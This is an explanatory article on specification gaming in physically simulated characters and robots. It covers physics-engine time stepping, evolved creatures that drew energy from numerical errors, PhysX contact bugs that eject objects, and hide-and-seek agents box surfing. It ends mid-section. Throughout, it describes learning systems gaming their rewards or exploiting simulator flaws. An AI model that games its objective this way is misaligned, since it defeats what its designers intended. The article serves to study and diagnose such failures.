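# Specification gaming in physics-simulated characters, and what imitating recorded motion does about it

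## Simulated bodies, learned control and three kinds of bad motion

A physically simulated character is a computer model of a human, an animal or a robot that moves only when forces act on it. It has mass, falls under gravity and must push against the ground to move around, whereas in ordinary computer animation an artist sets the poses and can ignore physics. Animators use simulated characters in games and films, biomechanists use them to study gait, and roboticists use them to test movements before trying them on a real machine. A common way to control them is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements, receives a score for each attempt and gradually favours those that score well.

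The score measures only what the designer specified, and the simulation only approximates real physics. Training therefore often produces motion that scores well but that no real body could perform.

### The body and its motors

Most simulated bodies are skeletons of rigid pieces, called links, connected at joints. MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a widely used simulation program, arranges the links in a tree, where the forearm's parent is the upper arm and the upper arm's parent is the torso. MuJoCo's *Overview* explains that a link without a joint is welded to its parent. Each joint adds ways to move, called degrees of freedom. A hinge at the knee adds one, and a ball joint at the shoulder adds three. Simple shapes fixed to the links, such as capsules and boxes, determine where the body touches the floor or itself.

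The simplest way to drive a character's joints is with motors that apply a torque, or turning force, directly at each joint. A simulated muscle instead pulls on a tendon that crosses one or more joints. Its force lags behind the command because the muscle's internal activation level takes time to rise and fall. A simulated skeleton moved by such muscles is called a musculoskeletal model.

Many designers put a PD controller (for "proportional-derivative") between the command and the motor. The command is then a target angle, and the rule computes the torque:

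torque = stiffness × (target angle − current angle) − damping × joint speed

A proportional-derivative controller acts like a spring with a shock absorber. With a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian and a damping of 2 newton-metre-seconds per radian, a knee that is 0.1 radians short of its target and closing at 1 radian per second receives 10 − 2 = 8 newton-metres of torque. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studies ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in simulation, where it receives 12 target angles 50 times a second. Unless the designer caps the torque, it can grow without limit as the target moves further from the joint's current angle.

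### One time step of a physics engine

The program that computes how the bodies move and collide is the physics engine. It advances the world in short time steps, often a few thousandths of a second each. Within one step, according to MuJoCo's *Computation*, the engine works out from the joint angles where every link is and which shapes touch. It adds up the forces from motors or muscles, from gravity and from the body's own rotation, and solves for the contact forces that keep the feet from sinking into the floor. The result is an acceleration for every degree of freedom. The whole calculation is Newton's second law written for a skeleton:

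M·a + c = τ + Jᵀ·f

Here M holds the masses and inertias, a the accelerations, and c gravity and the effects of rotation. The term τ holds the forces of motors, muscles and springs, f holds the forces from contacts and joint limits, and Jᵀ converts f into its effect on the joints. With a in hand, the engine moves time forward by a step of length h:

new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration

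new position = old position + h × new velocity

The *Numerical Methods Primer* for DART, another engine, describes nearly the same procedure, except that DART corrects the velocities for contact after updating them.

Each part of this is an approximation. The update treats acceleration as constant during the step, which lets small errors in energy build up, and the contact calculation only approximates how rubber and skin deform. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of the differences between simulators and the real world, also lists links that bend under load, friction that is hard to measure, and batteries whose voltage drops when a robot needs full torque as sources of error. Shorter steps reduce some of the error but take more computing time. According to MuJoCo's documentation, a model tuned for speed uses the longest step at which the simulation stays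 stable. Extreme conditions can usually still make it unstable, and reinforcement learning is good at producing them.

### Learning by trial and reward

*Humanoid*, a test task in the free Gymnasium library, is a standard example of the learning problem. A figure with 13 links and 17 hinge motors must walk forward as fast as possible without falling.

The state is everything the engine needs to compute the next step. For this body it consists of 24 numbers for position and 23 for velocity; a muscle-driven body would also need the muscle activations. The policy is the learned function, nearly always a neural network, that turns what the character senses into actions. Here it receives 348 numbers, including joint angles, speeds and the forces on each link, and returns 17, one torque command per motor. The engine holds each action for five time steps, so the policy acts every 0.015 seconds.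 The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends an interval of 0.01 to 0.1 seconds, since faster control allows finer movement but needs more decisions to cover the same time. An episode, meaning one attempt, lasts 1,000 actions, or 15 simulated seconds, but ends early if the torso drops below 1 metre or rises above 2.

The character's reward after every action is 5 points for being upright plus 1.25 points for each metre per second of forward speed, minus 0.1 times the sum of the squares of the 17 motor commands and a small amount for hard contacts. Running all 17 motors at their limit loses at most 0.27 points per action, which an extra 0.22 m/s of speed offsets. The reward has no term for what the arms do, or for whether a person would recognise the result as walking.

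Training begins with a policy that moves the body more or less at random. The program runs many episodes, adds up the rewards in each, usually counting later ones slightly less, and adjusts the network so that actions which led to higher totals than expected become more likely. It repeats this loop with the adjusted policy for millions of actions. Much of the work on simulated characters uses proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the policy. The designer's intentions affect training only through the reward, the body and the physics.

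### Specification gaming and three kinds of bad motion

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving what its designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term in *Specification gaming* for a collection of some 60 cases. In one of them, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead. Many researchers call this behaviour reward hacking.

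Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment, as well as the reward, as part of the specification. They describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designer had made a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics, probably without noticing they were assuming anything. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 newer anecdotes, similarly distinguishes systems that game the training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment.

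For moving bodies a finer division is useful, because motion can go wrong in three ways that call for different repairs.

A *simulator exploit* is motion that breaks the laws of physics and works only because of an error in the physics engine. For example, a simulated skater on frictionless ice might squeeze her knees together until they overlap slightly. The engine pushes the overlapping shapes apart in slightly the wrong direction, so every squeeze sends her forward. This violates conservation of momentum, because nothing outside her body has pushed her.

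A *body-model exploit* is a motion that obeys the simulated physics but requires more strength, speed or joint loading than the real body can manage. For example, a simulated sprinter whose hip motors have no torque limit might run 100 metres in six seconds. This obeys Newton's laws, and a machine with strong enough motors might be able to do it, but human muscle could not.

*Unnatural motion* is motion that the real body could perform but that humans or animals do not choose. For example, a simulated commuter might cross a station by hopping backwards on one leg with both arms straight up, which most healthy adults could do for a few metres.

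The skater's and the sprinter's motions are both physically infeasible, meaning impossible for a real body, but different tests expose them. The skater's motion usually fails when the simulation is rerun with a shorter time step or in another engine. The sprinter's motion passes that test and fails only when someone compares his joint torques with measured human strength. Faulting the commuter's motion requires observations of how people cross stations. Real cases can mix the kinds, for example when motors that are too strong slam a foot down hard enough to cause a contact error. It is debatable whether unnatural motion is always gaming. If the designer wanted only speed, a fast but ugly gait is a success. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from welcome to unwelcome and concede that they have no objective way to tell which are which.

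### Why training finds the errors

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected total of one reward and lowers that of the other. They prove that when all stochastic policies (those that choose actions with some probability) are allowed, two reward functions can avoid being hackable only if one of them is constant, meaning it rewards everything equally. They acknowledge that this standard is strict. The result shows that a stand-in for the true goal will rank some policies differently from that goal, but not whether training ever reaches those policies.

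A statistical argument gives a reason to expect that it will. The score in simulation is the true score plus an error:

simulated score = true score + simulator error

A search for the highest simulated score favours good policies, but it equally favours policies whose scores happen to be far too high.

Suppose a designer uses a simulator to find the fastest of 1,000 gaits, all of which would move a real robot at exactly 1 m/s. The simulator's errors in estimating speed are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The largest of 1,000 such errors is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning gait appears to reach 1 + 3.24 × 0.2, or about 1.65 m/s, though it would still move the robot at 1 m/s. This overestimate grows with the number of gaits compared, even if the simulator is no less accurate. The winner would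 appear to reach 1.31 m/s with 10 gaits and 1.97 m/s with a million.

If the gaits' true speeds also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the winner appears to reach about 1.92 m/s and truly reaches about 1.46, so half of the apparent gain from selection is real. Decision theorists call this overestimate the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Believing the top option's score is a mistake, but picking that option may well be the right decision, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out.

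Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, derived the version for robots and named it simulation optimization bias. They treat the simulator's physical settings, such as mass and friction, as random draws around unknown true values. If they choose the best policy separately for each draw, the average of the resulting scores is at least as high as the best average score that any single policy achieves across all draws. The bias is the difference between these two averages, so it is never negative, and it appears even when the errors in the settings average to zero.

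The example with 1,000 gaits, if anything, understates how much simulator errors can affect which gait is selected. It assumes that errors are independent and modest in size, but a single bug that added 5 m/s to one gait's speed would make that gait win regardless of the other 999. An engine's errors are also systematic. The same state and commands produce the same error every time, so repeating a trial does not average it out. Training also produces new gaits instead of choosing from a fixed list, so a policy that gains a little from an error becomes the starting point for policies that gain more.

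Singh's audit provides an example in which a neural network replaces the physics engine. He trained policies inside a published network that predicts the motion of the ANYmal D robot, then tested them in a MuJoCo model of the robot. The published network produced policies that could walk. He then fine-tuned 18 copies of the network on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 became more accurate at predicting one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. The evidence is limited to one robot on flat ground, with no hardware tests. Still, it fits the argument that average accuracy offers little protection, because training steers a policy toward states where the simulator predicts high reward, and its predictions may be wrong in those states.

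A high success rate can also hide the problem. In tests for *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026), every method compared produced simulated cabinets that a policy could close 100% of the time. Some of those cabinets had implausible physics, and the policies had learned to compensate by pushing repeatedly.

### Robots, randomized physics and recorded motion

The simplest way to check for simulator exploits is to run a policy trained in simulation on a physical robot, which is called sim-to-real transfer. Aljalbout and colleagues measure the success of this transfer by the performance gap, the difference between the total reward that the same policy collects in simulation and in reality. A simulator exploit should show up immediately on the robot, and might break it. This test isn't used for characters in films, and it can't be used for simulated humans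 because no hardware exists for them.

The usual precaution is domain randomization, in which the designer varies friction, mass and other physical settings during training so that the policy cannot rely on one set of values. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) describes the hope that a policy which copes with many versions of the physics will also cope with the true one. *PhysibleMDM* (2026) reports training a two-legged robot with body masses scaled by factors between 0.9 and 1.1 and foot friction between 0.4 and 0.8. Muratore and colleagues proved that simulation optimization bias shrinks or stays the same as the number of sampled versions rises, but their proof assumes that reality is another draw from the same range. If every version shares one faulty contact formula, varying the friction may not remove the fault.

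Motion capture, which records a person's or animal's movement as joint positions and angles over time, addresses the problem through the reward. Retargeting converts the recording to a body with different proportions and joints. The character is then rewarded for resembling the converted motion, called the reference motion. An artist can also draw a reference motion, or a program can generate one. The reference in *PhysibleMDM* is a generated five-second jump of 250 frames, each giving the position and orientation of the robot's trunk and the state of 20 joints. At each moment, a tracking reward scores how closely the character matches the current frame. *DynaMimic* (2026) lists several systems that have extended this method from animated characters to physical humanoid robots.

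A tracking reward would rule out the hopping commuter, and very likely the skater, because no recording contains anything like them. It narrows the search to motion close to what a real body has done, but it does not correct the physics. A character can match every recorded joint angle while its motors deliver torques that no muscle could, or while its feet rely on contact forces that no real floor would supply. The reference motion can also be at fault. *OmniTrack* (2026) starts from the observation that human motion, once converted to a robot's body, may be physically infeasible for the robot. A more realistic body, with muscles of measured strength in place of unlimited motors, would stop the sprinter. But the modeller would have to estimate many new quantities, and the policy could exploit an error in any of them.

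So a character that looks right may be right, or its exploits may have shifted to quantities that neither the reward nor the viewer checks. Copying recorded motion or building a more realistic body may remove the exploits or only hide them. Finding out which requires measuring, in each case, what the reward left out: the torques, the forces under the feet, the muscle activity, and what happens when a physical robot attempts the same motion.

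## Evolved creatures that gained energy from numerical errors

The earliest well-documented simulator exploits come from artificial evolution, which searches for good designs by breeding them. Karl Sims's 1994 video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows creatures built of rectangular blocks that swim, walk, jump and follow a light. Sims bred them with a program that tested each creature at a task and kept the most successful. The program then copied, combined and randomly altered the survivors' "genes", the coded instructions for growing a body and its controller, to make the next generation. A typical run had 300 creatures, of which a fifth survived each generation, and lasted 50 to 100 generations.

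Fitness, the score that decides which creatures survive, serves as a reward. For swimmers it was speed through simulated water, for walkers horizontal speed over about ten simulated seconds, and for jumpers the greatest height reached by the lowest body part. Sims capped the force at each joint in proportion to the cross-section of the parts it connected, much as thicker muscles are stronger, so creatures could not evolve unlimited strength. But the cap did not stop them from gaining energy through errors in the simulation.

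### Paddles, twitches and impossible jumps

In *The Power of Simulation*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles describes how some of Sims's creatures grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. A real body could not propel itself this way. Hayles attributes the motion to a bug in how the simulator handled conservation of momentum.

Her account is second-hand. Sims's 1994 technical papers do not describe creatures that moved by hitting themselves. They do contain the warning she quotes, that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, "or even round-off errors". Sims also offers a reel of outtakes showing unexpected methods of cheating, so the story is at least plausible.

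Better evidence comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes that Sims co-authored. His simulator at first used the simple Euler method to advance the motion, which worked well at ordinary speeds but could build up errors when parts moved fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and energy from these errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The jumpers exploited a different bug, in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air if two corners of its own body touched in a certain way. This may be the same fault that Hayles describes, or a related one.

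Lehman and colleagues do not explain how Sims noticed the bugs, but he routinely inspected the most successful creatures of each run, and a stack of blocks shooting into the air would have been easy to see. He fixed both bugs, and evolution then produced swimmers and jumpers that obeyed the laws of physics.

In another case, from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. He found no bug in the search, so he checked the simulator. The evolved software was producing forces too large for the computer to store, which made the number overflow and roll over to zero. The simulator then sometimes calculated that the aircraft and its pilot had felt no force at all, which earned a perfect score.

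This evidence is anecdotal. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. The people involved told the stories and the organizers checked them, so there is little reason to doubt that the exploits happened. But people wouldn't have submitted stories about creatures that swam normally, so the collection can't show how often evolution finds such errors. It also doesn't include measurements of the swimmers' energy, so estimating how large the effect could have been requires working through the method.

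### How the Euler method adds energy

A mass on a spring is the simplest model of a twitching limb. Let x be its distance from the resting position, v its velocity and ω its frequency in radians per second, with 2π radians to a full cycle. The spring gives it an acceleration of −ω²x. Erin Catto, in *Numerical Methods* (2015), a lecture for game programmers, uses this system to compare ways of stepping through time. The explicit Euler method calculates both updates from the old values, with a time step of length h:

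new v = v − hω²x

new x = x + hv

Per unit of mass, the energy is ½(v² + ω²x²), which adds the energy of motion to the energy stored in the spring. Without friction a real spring keeps this sum constant. To see what the method does to it, put the new values into v² + ω²x²:

(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)² = v² − 2hω²xv + h²ω⁴x² + ω²x² + 2hω²xv + h²ω²v²

The two terms containing xv cancel, and the rest factorizes:

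new energy = (1 + h²ω²) × old energy

Every step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (hω)², wherever the mass is in its swing. On a graph of velocity against position, the true motion traces a closed loop. Each Euler step moves along the tangent to the loop at the current point, so it always ends slightly outside the loop.

Suppose the step h is 10 milliseconds, or 100 steps a second. A slow limb with ω = 2 rad/s takes about three seconds per swing, and its energy grows by a factor of 1.0004¹⁰⁰, or about 4%, each second. A fast twitch with ω = 20 rad/s makes about three cycles a second, and its energy grows by a factor of 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about fiftyfold, in the same time. For small steps, energy grows over t seconds by a factor of roughly e^(hω²t), so a tenfold increase in frequency makes the exponent a hundred times larger.

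Water resistance sharpens the contrast between slow and fast motion. If drag gives the limb an acceleration of −cv, the average factor per step becomes 1 − hc + (hω)², so the limb gains energy only if ω is greater than √(c/h). With c = 1 per second and the same 10-millisecond step, the threshold is 10 rad/s. The slow limb loses about 62% of its energy in a second, while the twitch's energy still grows about nineteenfold. This fits the report that the simulator behaved well for ordinary motion and failed for fast motion.

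It may also explain why the swimmers twitched *small* parts. A spring's frequency is proportional to the square root of its stiffness divided by the inertia it moves, so a light part oscillates faster than a heavy one on the same spring. Sims's creatures had several joints and motors instead of one spring, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why selection for speed would favour twitching. A creature whose parts moved a little faster gained more energy from the numerical errors, and its offspring could build on that.

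### Shorter steps and other methods

With a step of 1 millisecond, the simulation takes ten times as many steps, and the fast twitch's energy grows by a factor of 1.0004¹⁰⁰⁰ per second, or about 1.5-fold instead of fiftyfold. With the drag assumed above, the threshold for gaining energy rises to about 32 rad/s, so this twitch would now lose energy, though a faster one could still gain it.

A much cheaper repair is to move the mass with its new velocity instead of its old one:

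new v = v − hω²x

new x = x + h × new v

This is the semi-implicit Euler method, and it is the same update given earlier for MuJoCo. It does not conserve the energy exactly, but it does conserve a quantity very close to it:

v² + ω²x² − hω²xv

Substituting the new values leaves this expression unchanged. Its last term alternates between positive and negative as the limb swings back and forth, so the energy rises and falls within each cycle and returns to its starting value instead of growing steadily. This requires no extra computation.

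Catto's third option, implicit Euler, calculates both updates from the new values, which means solving an equation at every step. Its error has the opposite sign. It divides the energy by 1 + (hω)² each time, so fast twitching drains energy from the limb. For a frictionless spring that starts stretched and at rest, the methods compare as follows:

| Method and time step | Energy after 1 second, slow limb (2 rad/s) | Energy after 1 second, fast twitch (20 rad/s) |
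|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler, 10 ms | 1.04 times the start | 50 times |
| Explicit Euler, 1 ms | 1.004 times | 1.5 times |
| Semi-implicit Euler, 10 ms | between 0.99 and 1.01 times | between 0.91 and 1.11 times |
| Implicit Euler, 10 ms | 0.96 times | 0.02 times |

A character trained in an engine with semi-implicit updates would not show the steady energy gain that this calculation suggests for Sims's swimmers. To that extent, the problem was specific to a simulator of the early 1990s. But the semi-implicit method is stable only while hω stays below 2, which means ω must stay below 200 rad/s at a time step of 10 milliseconds. A stiff motor on a light part can exceed that limit. For example, a PD controller with a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, turning a part with an inertia of 0.001 kg·m², gives about 316 rad/s if we ignore damping.

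Catto also shows a spinning capsule that becomes unstable under the semi-implicit method because the torque produced by its wobble grows with the square of its spin. Many engines leave this torque out, as Catto did for years. The simulations stayed stable, but a creature's staff in the game *Diablo 3* spun more than it should have.

Sims switched to a more accurate method, a Runge–Kutta scheme, which samples the forces several times within each step. His published simulator also shortened the step when the estimated error grew too large.

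Researchers who followed Karl Sims still had this problem, even with better methods. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt his system in 1999 and 2000 with a commercial engine, MathEngine, and a long time step of 0.05 seconds. They tried to limit the forces at the joints, but creatures still evolved whose forces and speeds were too great for the engine to resolve. Errors accumulated until the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings, checked for very high velocities, and stopped any trial that failed these checks. A shorter time step would have made the simulation more stable, but it would have slowed the tests, and they had hundreds of creatures to test in every generation.

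The biologist Thomas Ray used the same engine and welcomed the errors. He chose the parents of each generation by eye, and Taylor and Massey report that he selected some creatures because their parts flew apart and later came back together. This motion broke the laws of physics, but it wasn't specification gaming because Ray wanted it.

Making the step length variable can create a new loophole. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer steps for creatures with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected the contact. The engine then pushed the cells back out, which made the creatures vibrate across the floor. Cheney's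 team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the step. This exploit depended on evolution being able to redesign the body. A policy that controls a fixed body cannot lengthen the time step by shedding cells, although it can still move fast enough to make a given step too long.

### Creatures that fell over for speed

Some of the other evolved creatures gained speed without exploiting a numerical error. When Sims first rewarded average speed over the ground, some creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Height raises the score because a taller body's centre of mass moves further sideways as it falls. A uniform 10-metre pole that topples about its foot moves its centre of mass 5 metres sideways, which averages 0.5 m/s over a ten-second trial without any work from a motor.

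A shorter time step would remove the twitching swimmer's speed but not the falling tower's, because a real tower would fall the same way. Sims therefore changed the trial instead of the physics. He let each creature settle without friction or motor forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then measured its speed. Hayles describes a similar fix in a contest where two creatures competed for a cube. Tall creatures were winning by falling onto it, so Sims made taller ones start further back.

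Taylor and Massey saw milder versions of this problem. Some of their swimmers gave one strong push and then drifted to a halt. Others started folded up and unfolded in one direction during the trial, which shifted their centre of mass and counted as distance travelled. Giving more weight to speed late in the trial helped with the single-push swimmers, but populations still often got stuck on that strategy.

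Lehman and colleagues recount that Peter Krcah encountered two such loopholes in a row when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced motionless towers, whose centre of gravity was high from the start. He then scored creatures by how far the block that started closest to the ground rose above it. By this measure, some very tall creatures jumped nearly ten times as high as the earlier ones. He had to watch them to see that each was a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air.

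## Contact errors in physics engines and agents that used them

Sims's jumping blocks and Cheney's vibrating soft robots both gained their speed when two shapes touched. Most engines treat shapes as rigid rather than modelling how their surfaces deform, and they use different methods to calculate the force that keeps the shapes apart.

### What an engine does when two bodies touch

The engine starts by finding pairs of shapes that are close together. For each pair, it computes the distance between them and a direction, called the normal, along which to push them apart. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*, the company's PhysX engine creates contact points by default once two shapes come within 4 centimetres of each other, before they touch.

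When two shapes overlap, the distance between them is negative, and its size is the penetration depth. Some penetration is normal because the engine checks positions only once per step. A foot coming down at 1 m/s moves 4 millimetres in a 4-millisecond step, so it can be 3 millimetres above the floor at one check and 1 millimetre inside it at the next. A ball at 20 m/s moves 8 centimetres per step and can pass through a thin wall without overlapping it at any check, an error called tunnelling.

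The engine then computes a force at each contact that can push the bodies apart but not pull them together. Since the load on one foot depends on the load on the other, the engine has to solve for all the contacts together.

Friction depends on the separating force. The usual rule, Coulomb's, is

sideways friction force ≤ μ × separating force

where μ measures how rough the surfaces are. A 10-kilogram box presses on the floor with about 98 newtons, so with μ = 0.5 the floor can resist a sideways push of up to 49 newtons. Under a weaker push the box sticks, and under a stronger one it slides.

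The forces that this rule allows fill a cone when drawn as arrows from the contact point. A cone is awkward to compute with, so many engines replace it with a friction pyramid, which has flat sides. *Rigid Collision Resolution*, from the documentation of another engine, Genesis, describes a pyramid with four edges that fits inside the cone. This pyramid allows the full 49 newtons along its two axes, but only 49/√2, or about 35, halfway between them. The simulated box therefore slides more easily in some directions than in others, even on a uniform floor.

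### Soft and hard contacts

With hard contacts, bodies should not overlap at all, and the engine removes any overlap at once. PhysX does this within a single time step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. Below that maximum, the speed at which the bodies separate is roughly

separation speed = overlap ÷ time step

MuJoCo's soft contacts behave more like a stiff spring with a shock absorber. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, which follows MuJoCo's convention, gives the acceleration that the engine aims for:

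target acceleration = k × overlap − b × separation speed

The values of k and b come from a time constant, which is roughly how long the overlap should take to disappear. MuJoCo's default is 20 milliseconds, or five steps of 4 milliseconds.

MuJoCo's developers defend soft contacts in its documentation. They argue that all real materials give a little, and that engineers often make the parts of a robot that touch things soft on purpose. They also note that solving hard contacts with friction exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so engines with hard contacts rely on approximations too. One flaw of the soft model is that a box has to rise slightly before it can start to slide. This is realistic on rubber but not on steel, although the effect is small.

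Hard and soft contact models differ most when two bodies overlap deeply. Hard contacts push the bodies apart at high speed almost immediately, while soft contacts separate them over several steps, during which they still overlap.

### A can thrown out of its basket

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) audited five benchmarks that score robot policies in simulation. It found many episodes in which a policy put an object in the right place and the physics engine then ejected it.

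In one episode of the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, which runs on PhysX with a 4-millisecond step, a simulated robot had to put a can in a basket. The policy, LingBot-VA, placed the can inside the basket and let go. Within one step the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The 10-gram can gained 2.4 joules, enough to send it about 25 metres straight up without air resistance. The benchmark recorded the episode as a failure.

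The cause was a false contact, meaning that the engine reported an overlap between shapes that were not touching. Across 99 such events in this task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres. Removing that in one step requires a speed of

0.0215 m ÷ 0.004 s ≈ 5.4 m/s

which is close to the change of 4.36 m/s that Zhou and colleagues measured. It doesn't account for the most extreme case. The can that reached 22 m/s had a reported overlap of 27.5 millimetres, which gives only 6.9 m/s, so the solver must have added speed in some other way.

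Shortening the time step, which helped with Sims's twitching swimmers, could make this error worse. If the engine reported the same false overlap with a 1-millisecond step and removed it in the same number of steps, the can would leave at 21.5 m/s.

The false overlap came from a single number in PhysX's code. The engine represents the can and the basket as dozens of small convex pieces. To find the closest points between two pieces, it uses an algorithm called GJK, which builds triangles from their corners and discards any that are too small to be useful. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, discards a triangle when

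(2 × area)² ≤ 2⁻²³

with the area in square metres. For a right triangle with two equal sides of length L, the left side is L⁴, so the engine discards every such triangle with sides shorter than about 1.9 centimetres. The pieces of a thin basket wall are about that size. Once GJK has discarded a triangle that it needed, it stops early and returns the wrong points. The engine may then measure from the far side of the wall piece, and it reports the gap between the pieces plus the thickness of the wall as an overlap.

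PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the limit to 2⁻⁴⁶, which reduces the critical side length to about 0.35 millimetres. Zhou and colleagues ran the contact code outside the simulator on 20 recorded false contacts and 4 real ones. The code reproduced all 20 false contacts with the old limit but none with the new one, which still detected the 4 real contacts.

A video of the episode shows the can flying off but not what launched it, because the launch happens between two camera frames. Zhou and colleagues found the launch by recording every physics step and flagging objects that moved faster than gravity or the robot could have moved them. People still had to check the flags. In the can task, engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks fewer than a third of the flags they checked were real errors.

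### The same overlap in PhysX and MuJoCo

Zhou and colleagues compared how the engines remove an overlap by placing the can in the basket, without a robot, in 300 poses, nearly all with a real overlap of at least 5 millimetres. Both engines used the same shapes, masses and 4-millisecond step. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 m/s and travelled at least 4 centimetres.

| Engine and setting | Poses with a thrown can | Exit speed | Distance |
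|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
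| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

MuJoCo did far better with its default settings, but much of its advantage depends on an adjustable time constant. Shortening it from 20 to 8 milliseconds raised the share of thrown cans from 5% to 42%. Bullet, a third engine, was also sensitive to its settings. It pushed the can out of a 20-millimetre overlap at 1.02 m/s by default and at 10.22 m/s with stronger error correction.

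NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide* recommends the usual remedies: heavier objects, more solver iterations and a lower maximum separation speed. In this test, only lowering the maximum separation speed worked. Making the can heavier barely changed how often it was thrown, and adding solver iterations nearly doubled its speed.

Correcting the GJK limit does not fix errors caused by real overlaps. In another of the team's tests, a heavy cube landed on a light one in PhysX and sank 32 millimetres into it. The light cube shot out at 63 m/s both before and after the correction, nearly five times the speed any free fall in the scene could have produced. MuJoCo simulated the same scene without an error.

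However, soft contacts can't make up for a badly built scene. LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, has 2,000 stored starting positions, and 650 of them place an object partly inside the floor or table. MuJoCo pushes these objects out at up to 1.83 m/s before the policy acts.

### An error that policies did not seek

The false contacts mostly hurt the policies' performance. LingBot-VA failed 23 of its 90 attempts at the can task, and in 21 of these failures the engine had ejected the can. Zhou and colleagues replayed those 21 attempts with the same robot commands but capped the separation speed at 1 m/s from just before the ejection, and 18 succeeded. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, failed in the same way.

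Zhou and colleagues tested finished policies without training them further, so the policies could not learn to exploit this error. A few benefited by luck, because a can that flies up may fall back into the basket. A policy trained instead to throw the can as far as possible could learn to trigger the error by lowering the can gently against a thin wall.

Leaving the speed cap on for whole episodes lowered LingBot-VA's success rate at placing other objects in the basket from 90% to 50%. Correcting the GJK limit worked better. On five tasks with thin-walled containers or bowls, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 in the original engine, and attempts with an ejection fell from 12 to 0. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed.

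The rise from 89 to 98 is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because only 83 of the starting layouts were common to both engines. Of these, the policy succeeded on 8 only in the repaired engine and on 2 only in the original, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. A second policy, HyVLA, strengthens the case, as it succeeded in 290 of 300 attempts after the repair and 269 before it. The number of its attempts with an ejection fell from 40 to 1.

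In RoboLab, which also runs on PhysX, objects sometimes stick to a gripper after it has opened, and the cause is still unexplained. Ordinary friction isn't the cause, since an open gripper no longer squeezes the object. An automatic rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. Zhou and colleagues looked at 20 of the flagged episodes and confirmed that the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it in 10.

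### Hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that learned to use flaws in their simulated world. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained two sides to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The agents were simple round bodies that could push themselves around, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

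Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build forts from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the arena. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but after about 380 million games the seekers began to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. The team called this box surfing.

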